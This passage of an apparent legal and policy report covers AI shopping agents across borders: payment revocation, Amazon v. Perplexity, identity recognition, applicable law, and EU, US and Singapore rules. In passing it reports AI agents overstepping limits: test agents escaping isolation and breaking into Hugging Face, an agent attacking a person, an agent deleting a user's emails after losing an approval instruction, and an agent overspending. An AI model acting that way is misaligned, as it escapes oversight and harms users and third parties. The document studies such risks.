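Actual knowledge of a withdrawal needs its own rule. Suppose someone at the manufacturer calls a salesperson in Singapore at 10:02 to withdraw the agent's authority, but the salesperson tells no one and the seller's ordering system accepts the agent's order two minutes later. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, an oral notice takes effect when it is given to the person concerned, but the seller could argue that the salesperson was not that person. A standard could require each relying party to publish an address for urgent withdrawals and to send a signed receipt.

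These rules would bind the manufacturer and the seller if their contract or their trading platform's terms included them. Without an agreement or a statute, a court might still use the standard as evidence of what a careful seller does.

### When a payment can no longer be stopped

The seller in the example invoices only after shipping, but many agents pay immediately, and payments have their own rules on revocation.

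In the EU, these rules still come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), as implemented in national law. A new Payment Services Regulation and a third directive will replace it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted both on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). PwC Legal describes this as preparing an agreement with the European Parliament at second reading, and says the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force. In April, Clifford Chance estimated in *Impact of PSD3* (2026) that they would start to apply in the first half of 2028, but it expected formal adoption in the spring, so late 2028 now looks more likely.

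PSD2 sets a different deadline for each kind of payment.

| Payment | Last moment at which the payer can normally revoke it |
|---|---|
| Transfer that the payer orders from the bank | Before the bank receives the order |
| Transfer for a future date | End of the business day before that date |
| Direct debit | End of the business day before the agreed debit |
| Payment that starts with the seller, such as a card payment, or with a payment initiation service | Before the payer consents to it |

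After the deadline, the payer can revoke a payment only if the bank agrees. For direct debits and payments of the last kind, the seller must agree too. An agent that orders an instant transfer therefore leaves its user almost no time to change the order.

Under article 64, a payer who has consented to a series of payments may still withdraw that consent, and any further payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. This rule fits an agent with a standing permission quite well, but the bank has to learn of the withdrawal. If the user only presses "stop" in the agent's app, the bank may continue to pay. An agent provider could reduce this risk by forwarding each withdrawal to the bank and showing the user the bank's confirmation.

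### Who pays for an unauthorised payment

The payer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the debit. If a thief misused the payer's card or login, the payer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss, or all of it if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Once the payer has reported the theft, the bank bears any further loss unless the payer acted fraudulently.

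Businesses and their banks may agree to change several of these rules, including the 50-euro limit and the deadlines for revocation, so the manufacturer would have to read its contract with its bank. PSD2 covers the German bank's part of a payment to Singapore, but it does not bind the seller's bank there.

It is harder to say whether a payment is unauthorised when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a user gives an agent her card details and a limit of 200 euros, and it spends 400. She can argue that she never consented to the payment. PSD2 helps her somewhat, because a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank can reply that she deliberately gave the agent the means to pay, or that handing over her card details was grossly negligent. Signed limits like those in Google's AP2 would help both the user and the bank, because the bank could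 compare the amount with the limit before paying.

A bank's refund does not cancel the sale. The manufacturer's bank might refund 38,000 euros because the manufacturer had withdrawn its consent to payments by agents. If the order was binding under the law of representation, the manufacturer would still owe the seller the price.

Card users can also seek a chargeback by complaining to the bank that issued the card, for example because the goods never arrived, differed from their description or were never ordered. If the complaint meets the card network's rules, the bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which normally recovers it from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence such as a delivery receipt, and if the dispute continues, the network can decide it. Customers often have about 120 days to complain, depending on the network and the reason.

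This process is useful across borders because every bank in the network has accepted the same rules, so a buyer in Germany can get money back from a seller in Singapore without going to court in either country. But the network decides only whether the buyer gets a refund. A seller with a valid contract could still sue for the price, although few would for a purchase as small as a 30-dollar shirt.

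The usual grounds for a chargeback don't clearly cover purchases by agents. In Fortune's example, the customer told the agent not to buy the shirt, but the retailer correctly filled the order it received. If the bank treats the purchase as fraud, an honest retailer may lose both the shirt and the money. If it doesn't, the customer pays for the agent's mistake unless the agent's provider compensates her. A signed record of the instruction would show who was at fault, but the card networks would also need a rule that makes the provider pay in such a case.

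### Permission from the platform

A customer's permission doesn't settle whether an agent may use someone else's website. Amazon and Perplexity have disputed this since 2025. Perplexity's shopping agent, an optional assistant in its Comet web browser, takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's agents could not enter the Amazon store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the following month, arguing that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and an attack on users' choice.

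The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier case about Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The court in that case held that the users' consent was not enough.

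On appeal, Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity itself was accessing the store. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without Apple being the one accessing the store. It added that its servers never contacted Amazon's directly and that the software had no intent of its own.

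The Ninth Circuit largely agreed with Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers with its help. Because the anti-hacking law is also a criminal law, the court resolved doubts against liability. It was concerned that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers into accomplices to a crime.

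Judge Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and the meaning of "access" under the two laws. The result might differ if Perplexity controlled the assistant more closely. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as harm to others, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) likewise points to claims in contract, tort and intellectual property.

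Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, in which it says that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the appeals court. If Amazon can prove this, it could argue that the August ruling rested on the wrong facts.

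Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta says that Muse cannot see users' passwords.

Any contract claim by Amazon may be against its own customers, since they are the ones who accepted its terms. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that customers may be the more appropriate target, because a principal is liable for its agent's conduct. Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts but then reversed that decision. The article also discusses a lawsuit by the airline Ryanair against Booking Holdings, in which a court held that a company can be liable for directing someone else's unauthorised access. An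 agent's provider may therefore be liable even when another party visits the site.

In the US, the proposed AI AGENT Act would address how platforms treat agents. Until a law settles the matter, the seller in Singapore could forbid agents in its website's terms even though the manufacturer had permitted its agent to buy there. If the sub-agent ordered the parts by posing as a human customer, the manufacturer might be in breach of those terms and still owe the price. The terms could also allow the seller to cancel the order.

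A platform that withdraws permission has to tell people too. Amazon's letters reached Perplexity, but customers who used Comet may not have known about them. When Amazon blocked Muse, its customers saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Anyone who read that message and then sent an agent back to the store would find it hard to claim they didn't know Amazon objected.

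## Recognising foreign identities, credentials and revocations

Suppose a German issuer has certified the key the manufacturer uses to sign its agents' permissions. The seller's software in Singapore can check the manufacturer's signature as easily as software in Germany can. But if the manufacturer later denies having signed, a court in Singapore must decide what legal effect the German certificate has there.

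Credentials like this one often work well domestically but not across borders, according to UNCITRAL's *Preparatory work on enabling end-to-end trade digitalization and paperless trade* (2026), which summarises an expert meeting in January. Companies have to repeat identity checks they have already passed elsewhere, and some return to paper even though everyone involved has advanced digital systems.

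Recognition requires four things. The seller's country needs a way to judge whether the German issuer is reliable. Its law must define the certificate's effect, for example whether it counts as proof of who signed. There must be a rule for who bears the loss if the issuer certified an impostor. And the parties need to know who can revoke the certificate and when revocation takes effect abroad.

### UNCITRAL's test of equivalent reliability

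In 2022 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on identity management and trust services, which covers their recognition across borders. Identity management services check who someone is and issue credentials. Trust services provide assurance about data, for example about where a document came from or when someone signed it.

Under articles 25 and 26, a foreign service has the same legal effect as a domestic one if its method is reliable enough. If both countries use identical levels of reliability, the foreign method must reach at least the same level. Otherwise, a "substantially equivalent" level is sufficient. UNCITRAL (2023) explains in the accompanying guide that substantial equivalence does not mean compliance with strict technical requirements, which could become a barrier to trade.

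An authority can assess a service's reliability in advance and put the service on a public list, and anyone who doubts a listed service then has to produce evidence against it. If the service is not on a list, a court can assess its reliability once a dispute arises, considering such things as independent audits, security and the provider's assets. Neither the authority nor the court may take into account where the provider is located. A method also counts as reliable if it demonstrably worked in the case at hand, so if other evidence proves that the manufacturer signed the permission, the manufacturer cannot disown it by arguing that its signing method was too weak.

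Lists of assessed services suit AI agents better than judgments made two years later, because the seller's software has to decide during the transaction. Assessing services is expensive, but a country with few resources may rely on another country's assessment.

Two authorities applying the test could still reach different conclusions about the same issuer, because the Model Law does not define common levels of reliability. Global agreement on those levels would have been hard to reach. The Model Law also doesn't oblige anyone to use a particular service, so the seller could refuse every German certificate even if Singapore had enacted the whole text. If another law requires a specific procedure, such as showing a passport, that requirement still applies.

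### Liability and revocation under the Model Law

Suppose the issuer skipped its own checks and certified an impostor as the manufacturer. When providers breach their duties, the Model Law makes them liable to relying parties for the resulting losses. This helps the seller, which has no contract with the issuer.

The issuer can limit its liability by capping the value of transactions its service may be used for, as long as relying parties can easily find the cap. If the cap were 20,000 euros and the seller relied on the certificate for a 38,000-euro order, the wording could mean that the issuer owes nothing or that it still owes up to 20,000 euros. National law decides what degree of fault is necessary and how much the seller can recover, so the same mistake could cost the issuer different amounts in different countries.

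The Model Law's rules on revocation are less detailed. Identity providers must have procedures for suspending and revoking credentials, and customers must report a stolen key. But the Model Law sets no deadline for revocation and does not specify when a revocation in one country takes effect in another. The most sensible reading is that a revoked credential no longer identifies anyone, so there is no result for the other country to recognise. UNCITRAL's guide supports this reading by warning against recognising credentials that remain unchanged after an attacker has compromised the service that issued them.

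Countries can also disagree about the issuer. If Germany removed the issuer from its list and Singapore did not, Singapore would continue to presume that the issuer's certificates were reliable. A cross-border standard could require each authority to notify the others immediately when it removes an issuer, and let any of them suspend automatic acceptance while it investigates. The lists should record the time of each change, because a signature made before the removal may still be valid.

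Revoking the manufacturer's certificate is different from withdrawing the agent's permission. After 10:00 the manufacturer still existed and controlled its key, so its certificate remained valid. Whether the withdrawal was effective against the seller depends on the law of representation, and therefore on which country's law applies.

### Whether an AI agent can have a recognised identity

The Model Law defines identity as a set of attributes that distinguishes "a person", and the guide limits this to physical and legal persons; an AI agent is neither. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) records one view from the preparatory work on automated contracting that the word "person" in an earlier text presupposes a capacity to contract, which machines lack.

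The rules on trust services are more useful because they apply to any data message, whatever it describes. The manufacturer could put an electronic seal, an organisation's equivalent of a signature, on a statement that the holder of a certain key may order parts. Under the Model Law, a court in Singapore could then recognise that the statement came from the manufacturer and was unaltered. The agent itself would have no recognised identity, but the seller would have what it needs to invoice the manufacturer.

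This approach works less well further down the chain, where the purchasing agent signs the next statement with its own key. That signature has a recognised origin only if the law treats it as coming from the company that runs the agent. A standard could require each operator to seal a list of its agents' keys, so that every signature in the chain could be traced to a company.

Few legislatures, if any, have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments during 2024. In 2025 the Kyrgyz Republic adopted a Digital Code that, like the Model Law, combines advance listing with later assessment. UNCITRAL does not call it an enactment. More such laws may follow in the Commonwealth, since the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* (2025) covers identity management and trust services.

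### How recognition works inside the EU

The EU has binding rules in its eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which it amended substantially in 2024. Each member state supervises the issuers on its own territory, and the other states must accept the result.

1. An accredited body audits the German issuer, which sends the report to the German supervisory authority.
2. The authority checks the report and grants the issuer's service "qualified" status.
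3. Germany adds the service to its trusted list, a signed register that software can read. The European Commission publishes a central list that points to all the national ones.
4. The issuer verifies the manufacturer's identity and gives it a qualified certificate for electronic seals.
5. The manufacturer seals the agent's permission.
6. A seller in France finds the issuer on the German list, checks the seal and confirms that the issuer has not revoked the certificate.

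A French court must then presume that the permission came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it. A qualified signature, which only a human can make, has the same effect as a handwritten one. If a qualified issuer causes a loss by breaching its duties, the law presumes that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise.

Seals suit automated transactions better than signatures do. A seal only requires the company to have control of the signing key, while an advanced or qualified signature requires the signer to have sole control of it, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that signs on its own initiative.

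eIDAS also gives a clear answer on revocation. It takes effect when the issuer publishes it, and the issuer can never reverse it. However, the issuer has up to 24 hours after a request to publish, so qualified certificates suit a company's own identity better than its agents' permissions.

The seller is in Singapore, outside this system, so courts there do not have to apply the presumptions. But the trusted lists are public, so the seller can still use them to decide whom to trust.

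### Identity wallets and European Business Wallets

The 2024 amendments added the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which people can keep official identity data and other credentials and choose which details to disclose. Every member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026, but use is voluntary. Services that want to accept the wallet must register in the member state where they are based, so a seller in Singapore has no obvious place to register.

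The amended regulation does not mention AI agents. It covers the identity of natural and legal persons, and of natural persons who represent others. Its definition of an attribute is broader and includes the qualities and permissions of "an object". An issuer might therefore be able to certify an agent's qualities or permissions by treating it as an object, but a court might not agree.

A second kind of wallet, the European Business Wallet, is meant for organisations. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on Regulation on establishment of European Business Wallets* lists functions such as sharing credentials, sealing documents and sending registered electronic messages. Registered messages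 could help with revocations, because they prove when a notice arrived.

A company could also use its wallet to give mandates to authorised representatives. Only businesses and public bodies could own these wallets, so an AI agent could not, and it does not clearly qualify as a representative either. The manufacturer would be safer sealing a separate permission for the agent and giving the mandate to the first US company, if the final rules permit a foreign representative.

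Even a valid mandate in the wallet would not prove that the representative can bind the company. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets*, the Council does not want the wallet's authorisation system to affect powers of attorney under national and EU law. A wallet could therefore show a valid mandate after the authority behind it had ended, for example because a court had declared a document void. The wallet and the legal position would match more often if national law treated a withdrawal in the wallet as a withdrawal of the power of attorney.

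The proposal for European Business Wallets is not yet law. BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an automated legislative tracker, listed it as under negotiation between Parliament and Council, with its latest activity on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reported that EU leaders want an agreement before the end of the year. After an agreement, companies would still have to wait for technical rules and approved providers.

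### Services from outside the EU

Under article 14 of eIDAS, a foreign trust service can have the same legal effect as a qualified EU service if the Commission recognises it in an implementing act or the EU concludes an agreement with the provider's country. Foreign providers must meet the requirements that apply to EU providers, and their country must publish a trusted list. Under an agreement, the other country must also recognise qualified services from the EU.

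eIDAS is stricter than UNCITRAL's test, because a court cannot give a foreign service qualified status just because it finds the service equally reliable. A seal from an unrecognised issuer in Singapore would still be admissible in Germany, since eIDAS does not let courts reject a seal solely because it lacks qualified status. But whoever relied on the seal would have to prove where it came from.

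Even jurisdictions with similar principles may have no arrangement for mutual recognition. Participants at UNCITRAL's meeting found that the EU and Canada both emphasise privacy, user control and transparency, but identified the lack of a formal recognition mechanism between them as a key gap.

### Three designs for trust across borders

States could recognise one another's issuers, as EU members do. Alternatively, everyone could trust one global root, such as the one GLEIF runs for the vLEI, a signed credential that ties a company to its key. In an open system, anyone could publish a key, and each relying party would decide whom to trust.

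| Design | What the seller relies on | How a new company joins |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Lists of issuers that its own government accepts | It uses an issuer from a recognised country |
| Global root | The root's key and the issuers that the root authorises | An authorised issuer verifies it |
| Open resolution | Its own judgement of the key and of anyone who vouches for it | It publishes a key |

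Mutual recognition offers the most legal certainty but spreads slowly. If every pair of countries needed its own agreement, *n* countries would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 190 for 20 countries and 18,528 for the 193 members of the United Nations. Multilateral treaties reduce the number but are hard to negotiate. UNCITRAL reports that one is in preparation for the transport corridor between Europe, the Caucasus and Asia, where member states have asked for more detailed provisions and alignment with national rules.

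Governments may object that recognition makes them depend on foreign supervisors they cannot control. A state can address this concern by keeping the right to suspend recognition. Companies from countries without recognition agreements are at a greater disadvantage, since they have little influence over their government's diplomacy. Unilateral recognition would help them, and the Model Law permits it.

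Some states use trusted third parties to verify foreign signatures on behalf of local users. Kazakhstan's 2026 Digital Code relies on them, and Russian law has provided for them since 2020. These third parties spare sellers from learning every foreign system, but if a country has only one, its failure interrupts all checks. Having several providers would reduce that risk.

A global root of trust avoids most of the diplomacy needed for countries to recognise each other's credentials. *Organizational Identity for Cross-border Digital Trade* (Marin and Castellani, 2025) proposes using the vLEI to achieve technical and legal interoperability under the Model Law. Marin works for GLEIF, which operates the vLEI system, and Castellani works for UNCITRAL's secretariat, so the case for the vLEI comes partly from its operator.

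One objection is that GLEIF alone would decide which issuers the whole world accepts. It answers to a committee of public authorities, mostly financial regulators, so it has more public oversight than an ordinary company. A government that still distrusted it could refuse to give its credentials any special legal effect. A stolen root key would affect every country, though requiring several people to approve each use makes that damage less likely.

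A shared private system can also exclude those who have not joined. Singapore has long accepted electronic bills of lading, the documents that entitle their holder to collect shipped goods, but UNCITRAL reports that hardly anyone uses them. One reason is that all parties to a transaction had to join the same platform and accept its contract. The vLEI is more open because a seller can check one without being a customer of its issuer. But it does not cover private consumers, and small firms may find the fees hard to justify.

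With open resolution, a small manufacturer can publish a key today, for example in a DID document or on its website, without permission from a government or a foundation. The seller must then check whether the key belongs to a real company that is likely to pay. Large firms can employ people for this, but small sellers would probably buy a ready-made list of trusted issuers. A few list-makers could gain as much influence as a global root, as browser makers did with website certificates. Sellers could still switch lists or add a customer themselves.

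Governments may also dislike a system with unsupervised issuers. They could still require a recognised credential for sensitive goods but not for ordinary purchases. The legal effect of an openly published key is uncertain in advance, although a court could later find the key reliable under the Model Law.

A standard could support more than one of these designs by defining a single format in which a company presents several proofs of the same key, such as an EU seal and a vLEI. The seller would accept whichever proof its own rules allowed. The format would have to specify what happens if one issuer revokes its credential and the other doesn't. For a large order, the seller should stop and ask, because the revocation may be the first sign that someone has stolen the key.

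### What digital trade agreements add

Trade agreements increasingly refer to digital identity but rarely provide for putting it into operation, according to UNCITRAL's summary of the January meeting. For example, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand promised in their Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020 to "endeavour" to make their digital identity systems work together. That commits them to trying, but does not settle whether a seller should accept a particular credential.

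The EU and Singapore signed a Digital Trade Agreement in May 2025 with rules on electronic contracts and authentication. Such rules generally prevent a country from rejecting a contract or signature merely because it is electronic. They would stop Singapore from rejecting the manufacturer's seal on that ground, but would not give the seal the presumption of origin it has in France.

Trade agreements usually cover automated contracts only indirectly. Members of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, must keep their laws consistent with the principles of either UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce or the 2005 UN Electronic Communications Convention. Only the Convention expressly protects contracts that nobody reviewed, so a member that follows the Model Law has not necessarily promised that protection. The planned ASEAN Digital Economy Framework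 Agreement aims to align its members with recognised international standards and model laws, and could go further by naming UNCITRAL's 2022 and 2024 texts.

### Which law and which court

Different laws can govern different parts of the same purchase, for example when a German court hears a dispute between parties who have not agreed on which law applies.

| Question | Source of the rule | Law that would probably apply |
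|---|---|---|
| What do the buyer and seller owe each other? | The UN sales convention and the EU's Rome I Regulation | The convention, and Singapore law for matters it does not cover |
| Did a representative have authority to bind the manufacturer? | The German rule on powers of attorney | Often the law of the place where the representative has its business |
| What does the first US company owe the manufacturer? | Rome I | The law of the US state where the company is based |
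| Who compensates an outsider whose website a sub-agent damaged? | The EU's Rome II Regulation | Singapore law, if the damage occurred there |

Rome I would normally apply the law of the seller's country to a sale of goods, but it expressly excludes the question of whether a representative can bind a principal. Germany's own rule on that question generally applies the law of the place where a commercial representative has its place of business. If the court treated the first US company as the representative, the effect of the 10:00 withdrawal might depend on the law of a US state that neither the buyer nor the seller had considered. Software has no place of business of its own, so if the seller could not tell where that company was based, the court would have to look for another connection.

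The 1978 Hague Agency Convention also defaults to the law of the representative's place of business, with exceptions that lead to the law of the place where the representative acted. It does not solve the problem, because only Argentina, France, the Netherlands and Portugal apply it.

Under the German rule, a principal can choose the law that governs a power of attorney in advance, if both the representative and the other party know of the choice. A standard could therefore include a field for the governing law in every signed permission. The seller would see the chosen law before accepting the order and could refuse an unfamiliar one. A Singapore court would apply its own rules on such a choice, so the seller's terms should name the same law.

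The parties also need a court whose judgment can be enforced where the loser has assets. If they have not agreed on a court, the seller can sue the manufacturer in Germany. If the contract gives the courts of Singapore exclusive jurisdiction, German courts must generally enforce their judgment, because both the EU and Singapore have joined the 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements. An arbitration clause leads to an award that can be enforced in more countries, as Germany, Singapore and the United States have all joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards.

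Neither clause automatically binds the second US company, which has no contract with the seller. A trading platform could bind everyone by requiring each operator to accept the platform's rules before that operator's agents may place orders.

### Obtaining records from abroad

The seller may need the second US company's record of the 10:04 order. If the company refuses, the seller can ask a court in Singapore to send a formal request to the United States under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention, which Germany, Singapore and the United States have joined. The US authorities pass the request on, and a US court can order the company to produce the record, but the process often takes months.

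A US statute offers a more direct route by letting someone involved in a foreign lawsuit ask the federal court in the district where a company is based to order it to hand over documents. The judge may refuse or narrow the request. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that the statute does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad. An arbitration clause could therefore make evidence harder to get, while making an award easier to enforce.

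Requests for records in Germany have to be precise. The Hague Convention lets states refuse the broad requests for documents that are common before trials in the United States, and Germany accepts them only under narrow conditions. With the trace identifiers proposed for agents' records, the seller could ask for a specific delegation record by its identifier instead of everything the manufacturer holds about its agents.

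Records can also contain personal data. The EU's data protection rules allow transfers to other countries when necessary for a legal claim, but the manufacturer should still remove details the claim does not require.

None of these procedures can recover a deleted record. If the second US company keeps its records for thirty days, a request that takes three months will arrive too late. A platform's rules could require operators to preserve the relevant records as soon as they receive notice of a dispute, and to deliver them within a fixed time. The seller would then need a foreign court only if an operator broke those rules.

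## What governments require, and how far their orders reach

The seller in Singapore needs a contract or a court order to get records from the second US company. A public authority can often demand records directly, and may be able to order a company to stop offering an agent. To do either, it needs a law that covers the agent and a way to make a foreign company obey.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. In the purchase, the US companies would probably be providers and the German manufacturer a deployer. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if someone in the EU uses what their system produces, so the US companies cannot avoid it just by keeping their computers in the US. The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the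 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain products, such as machinery, and stand-alone systems for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing whether a person should get credit. Buying machine parts is not on the list, so these duties would not cover the manufacturer's purchasing agent.

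The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Authorities can obtain them with a reasoned request, but the Act gives a seller no similar right. Six months is short for a commercial dispute, since a party in Singapore normally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

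Article 14 deals with human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A safe state is hard to define for an agent, because ending its program does not remove a task already waiting in another company's queue. A technical standard could require what Zhu and Wang call quiescence, a state in which the withdrawn permission can no longer cause new effects. The stop button is also meant for the deployer's staff, and article 14 does not require anyone to tell a seller when they press it.

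Providers must put their name and address on a high-risk system, its packaging or its documentation. These details identify the provider to the customer who bought the system, but a seller that receives an order from an agent doesn't see them.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. The amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), attributes the difficulties in applying the rules to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

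The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT points out. The duty adds little in the purchase, because the sub-agent's order goes from one program to another. If a salesperson read the order, they would learn from the notice that an AI had sent it, but not on whose behalf.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, so a hobbyist who ran an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh would probably be exempt.

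### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. On the same day, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 agents carried out the attack, and Warner cited the incident. But the bill mainly concerns agents that act for consumers on large websites, whereas escaped agents have no user who authorised them and would not register.

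The bill builds on a June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which is the source of the detailed wording below. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced version describes the same main elements and reports no changes to the rules on delegation, registration or records.

The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Users would have a right to appoint such agents, and platforms would have to give the agents access on the same terms as the user. A large platform is one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Amazon would presumably qualify, but the parts seller in Singapore would not.

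A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection authority, before its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by certifying their own compliance. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

Someone who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so the bill would reach hobbyists whom the EU exempts. The planned list, which CyberScoop described as a way to "establish human ownership" of agents, would identify providers, but a platform would still need separate proof of which user an agent was acting for. The FTC would have to write rules for verifying that.

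The draft would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told the agent to delete. This exception protects privacy, but it would also let a buyer delete evidence before a dispute. The draft gives platforms no right to see the agent's records, so they would have to rely on their own.

An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the recipient would take on the same duties. If this rule applied to the purchase, the manufacturer would have to agree specifically to the second US company's involvement, so it would already know that the sub-agents existed.

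The wording is less clear about agents that belong to the same provider. The ban covers transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", and the last four words may or may not apply to "agent". A provider whose agent starts hundreds of short-lived sub-agents would need to know whether each one requires the user's consent.

A platform could block an agent on four main grounds:

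- The provider has not registered.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.
- The customer has withdrawn consent.
- The agent does not meet the platform's published privacy and security standards.

If a platform refused an agent under its own standards, it would have to explain the refusal to the provider and report it to the FTC. The provider would get time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, during which the platform could keep the agent out. The FTC could overturn an arbitrary refusal. Platforms could also charge reasonable fees for heavy use.

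Losing advertising income is not on the list, so Amazon would need a different reason to exclude a registered shopping agent. But the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate "door", where platforms can check them and revoke their access. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

The draft bill would require an easy way for users to withdraw consent and a mechanism for promptly telling the platform when they do. NIST would have to identify or develop standards for communicating withdrawals in real time. Neither provision sets a deadline in minutes. The bill also does not specify when an agent legally binds its user or who bears the loss if an authenticated agent exceeds its permission.

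### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over legislation. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, advises organisations that build agents or use other companies' agents. IMDA plans to keep revising the framework.

The January version of Singapore's framework advised making agents identifiable by tying each one to a human user or department that authorises its actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. In its advice on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails, IMDA recommends giving the agent its own identity and credentials and logging every action so that each can be attributed.

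IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides. An agent that follows a fixed shopping list but can order from any supplier has little freedom and a lot of access. IMDA says organisations should restrict both according to the possible damage and consider whether they could reverse the agent's actions. A sale is harder to undo than a change to an internal calendar because it creates obligations to someone else. Organisations should also consider how much they can see and control if another company runs the agent, as in the manufacturer's case.

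Organisations should define who is responsible for what, both internally and with suppliers. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. People may come to approve everything automatically. For example, a manager who approves every large order within two seconds is probably doing so without reading it. IMDA therefore suggests monitoring how often approvers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

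Where possible, the approval rule should also be built into the system rather than given to the model as an instruction. An agent may bypass or lose such an instruction, and Yue's agent lost one.

The framework illustrates this advice with a case study of Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was practical.

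| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act once the user confirms, with a sample of cases reviewed every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing permissions or security settings | Nothing |

The last row matters for any system of delegation, because an agent that can change permissions might be able to widen its own. The example comes from the company itself and concerns internal work, where one organisation controls everything. The two US companies in the purchase do not have to follow the framework, although their customers could require it by contract. A Singapore court might also treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

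### How the duties compare

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US AI AGENT Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Bill | Voluntary guidance |
| Who must be identifiable? | The provider and, if it is outside the EU, its local representative | The agent's provider, and the user for whom it requests access | The person or department responsible for the agent |
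| What must the records cover? | Events that the system logs automatically | The agent's actions, in real time | All of the agent's actions |
| Who can stop the agent or withdraw permission? | The deployer's staff can stop it, and the provider or an authority can take it off the market | The user can withdraw consent, a platform can block the agent, and the FTC can deregister the provider | The organisation that uses it |

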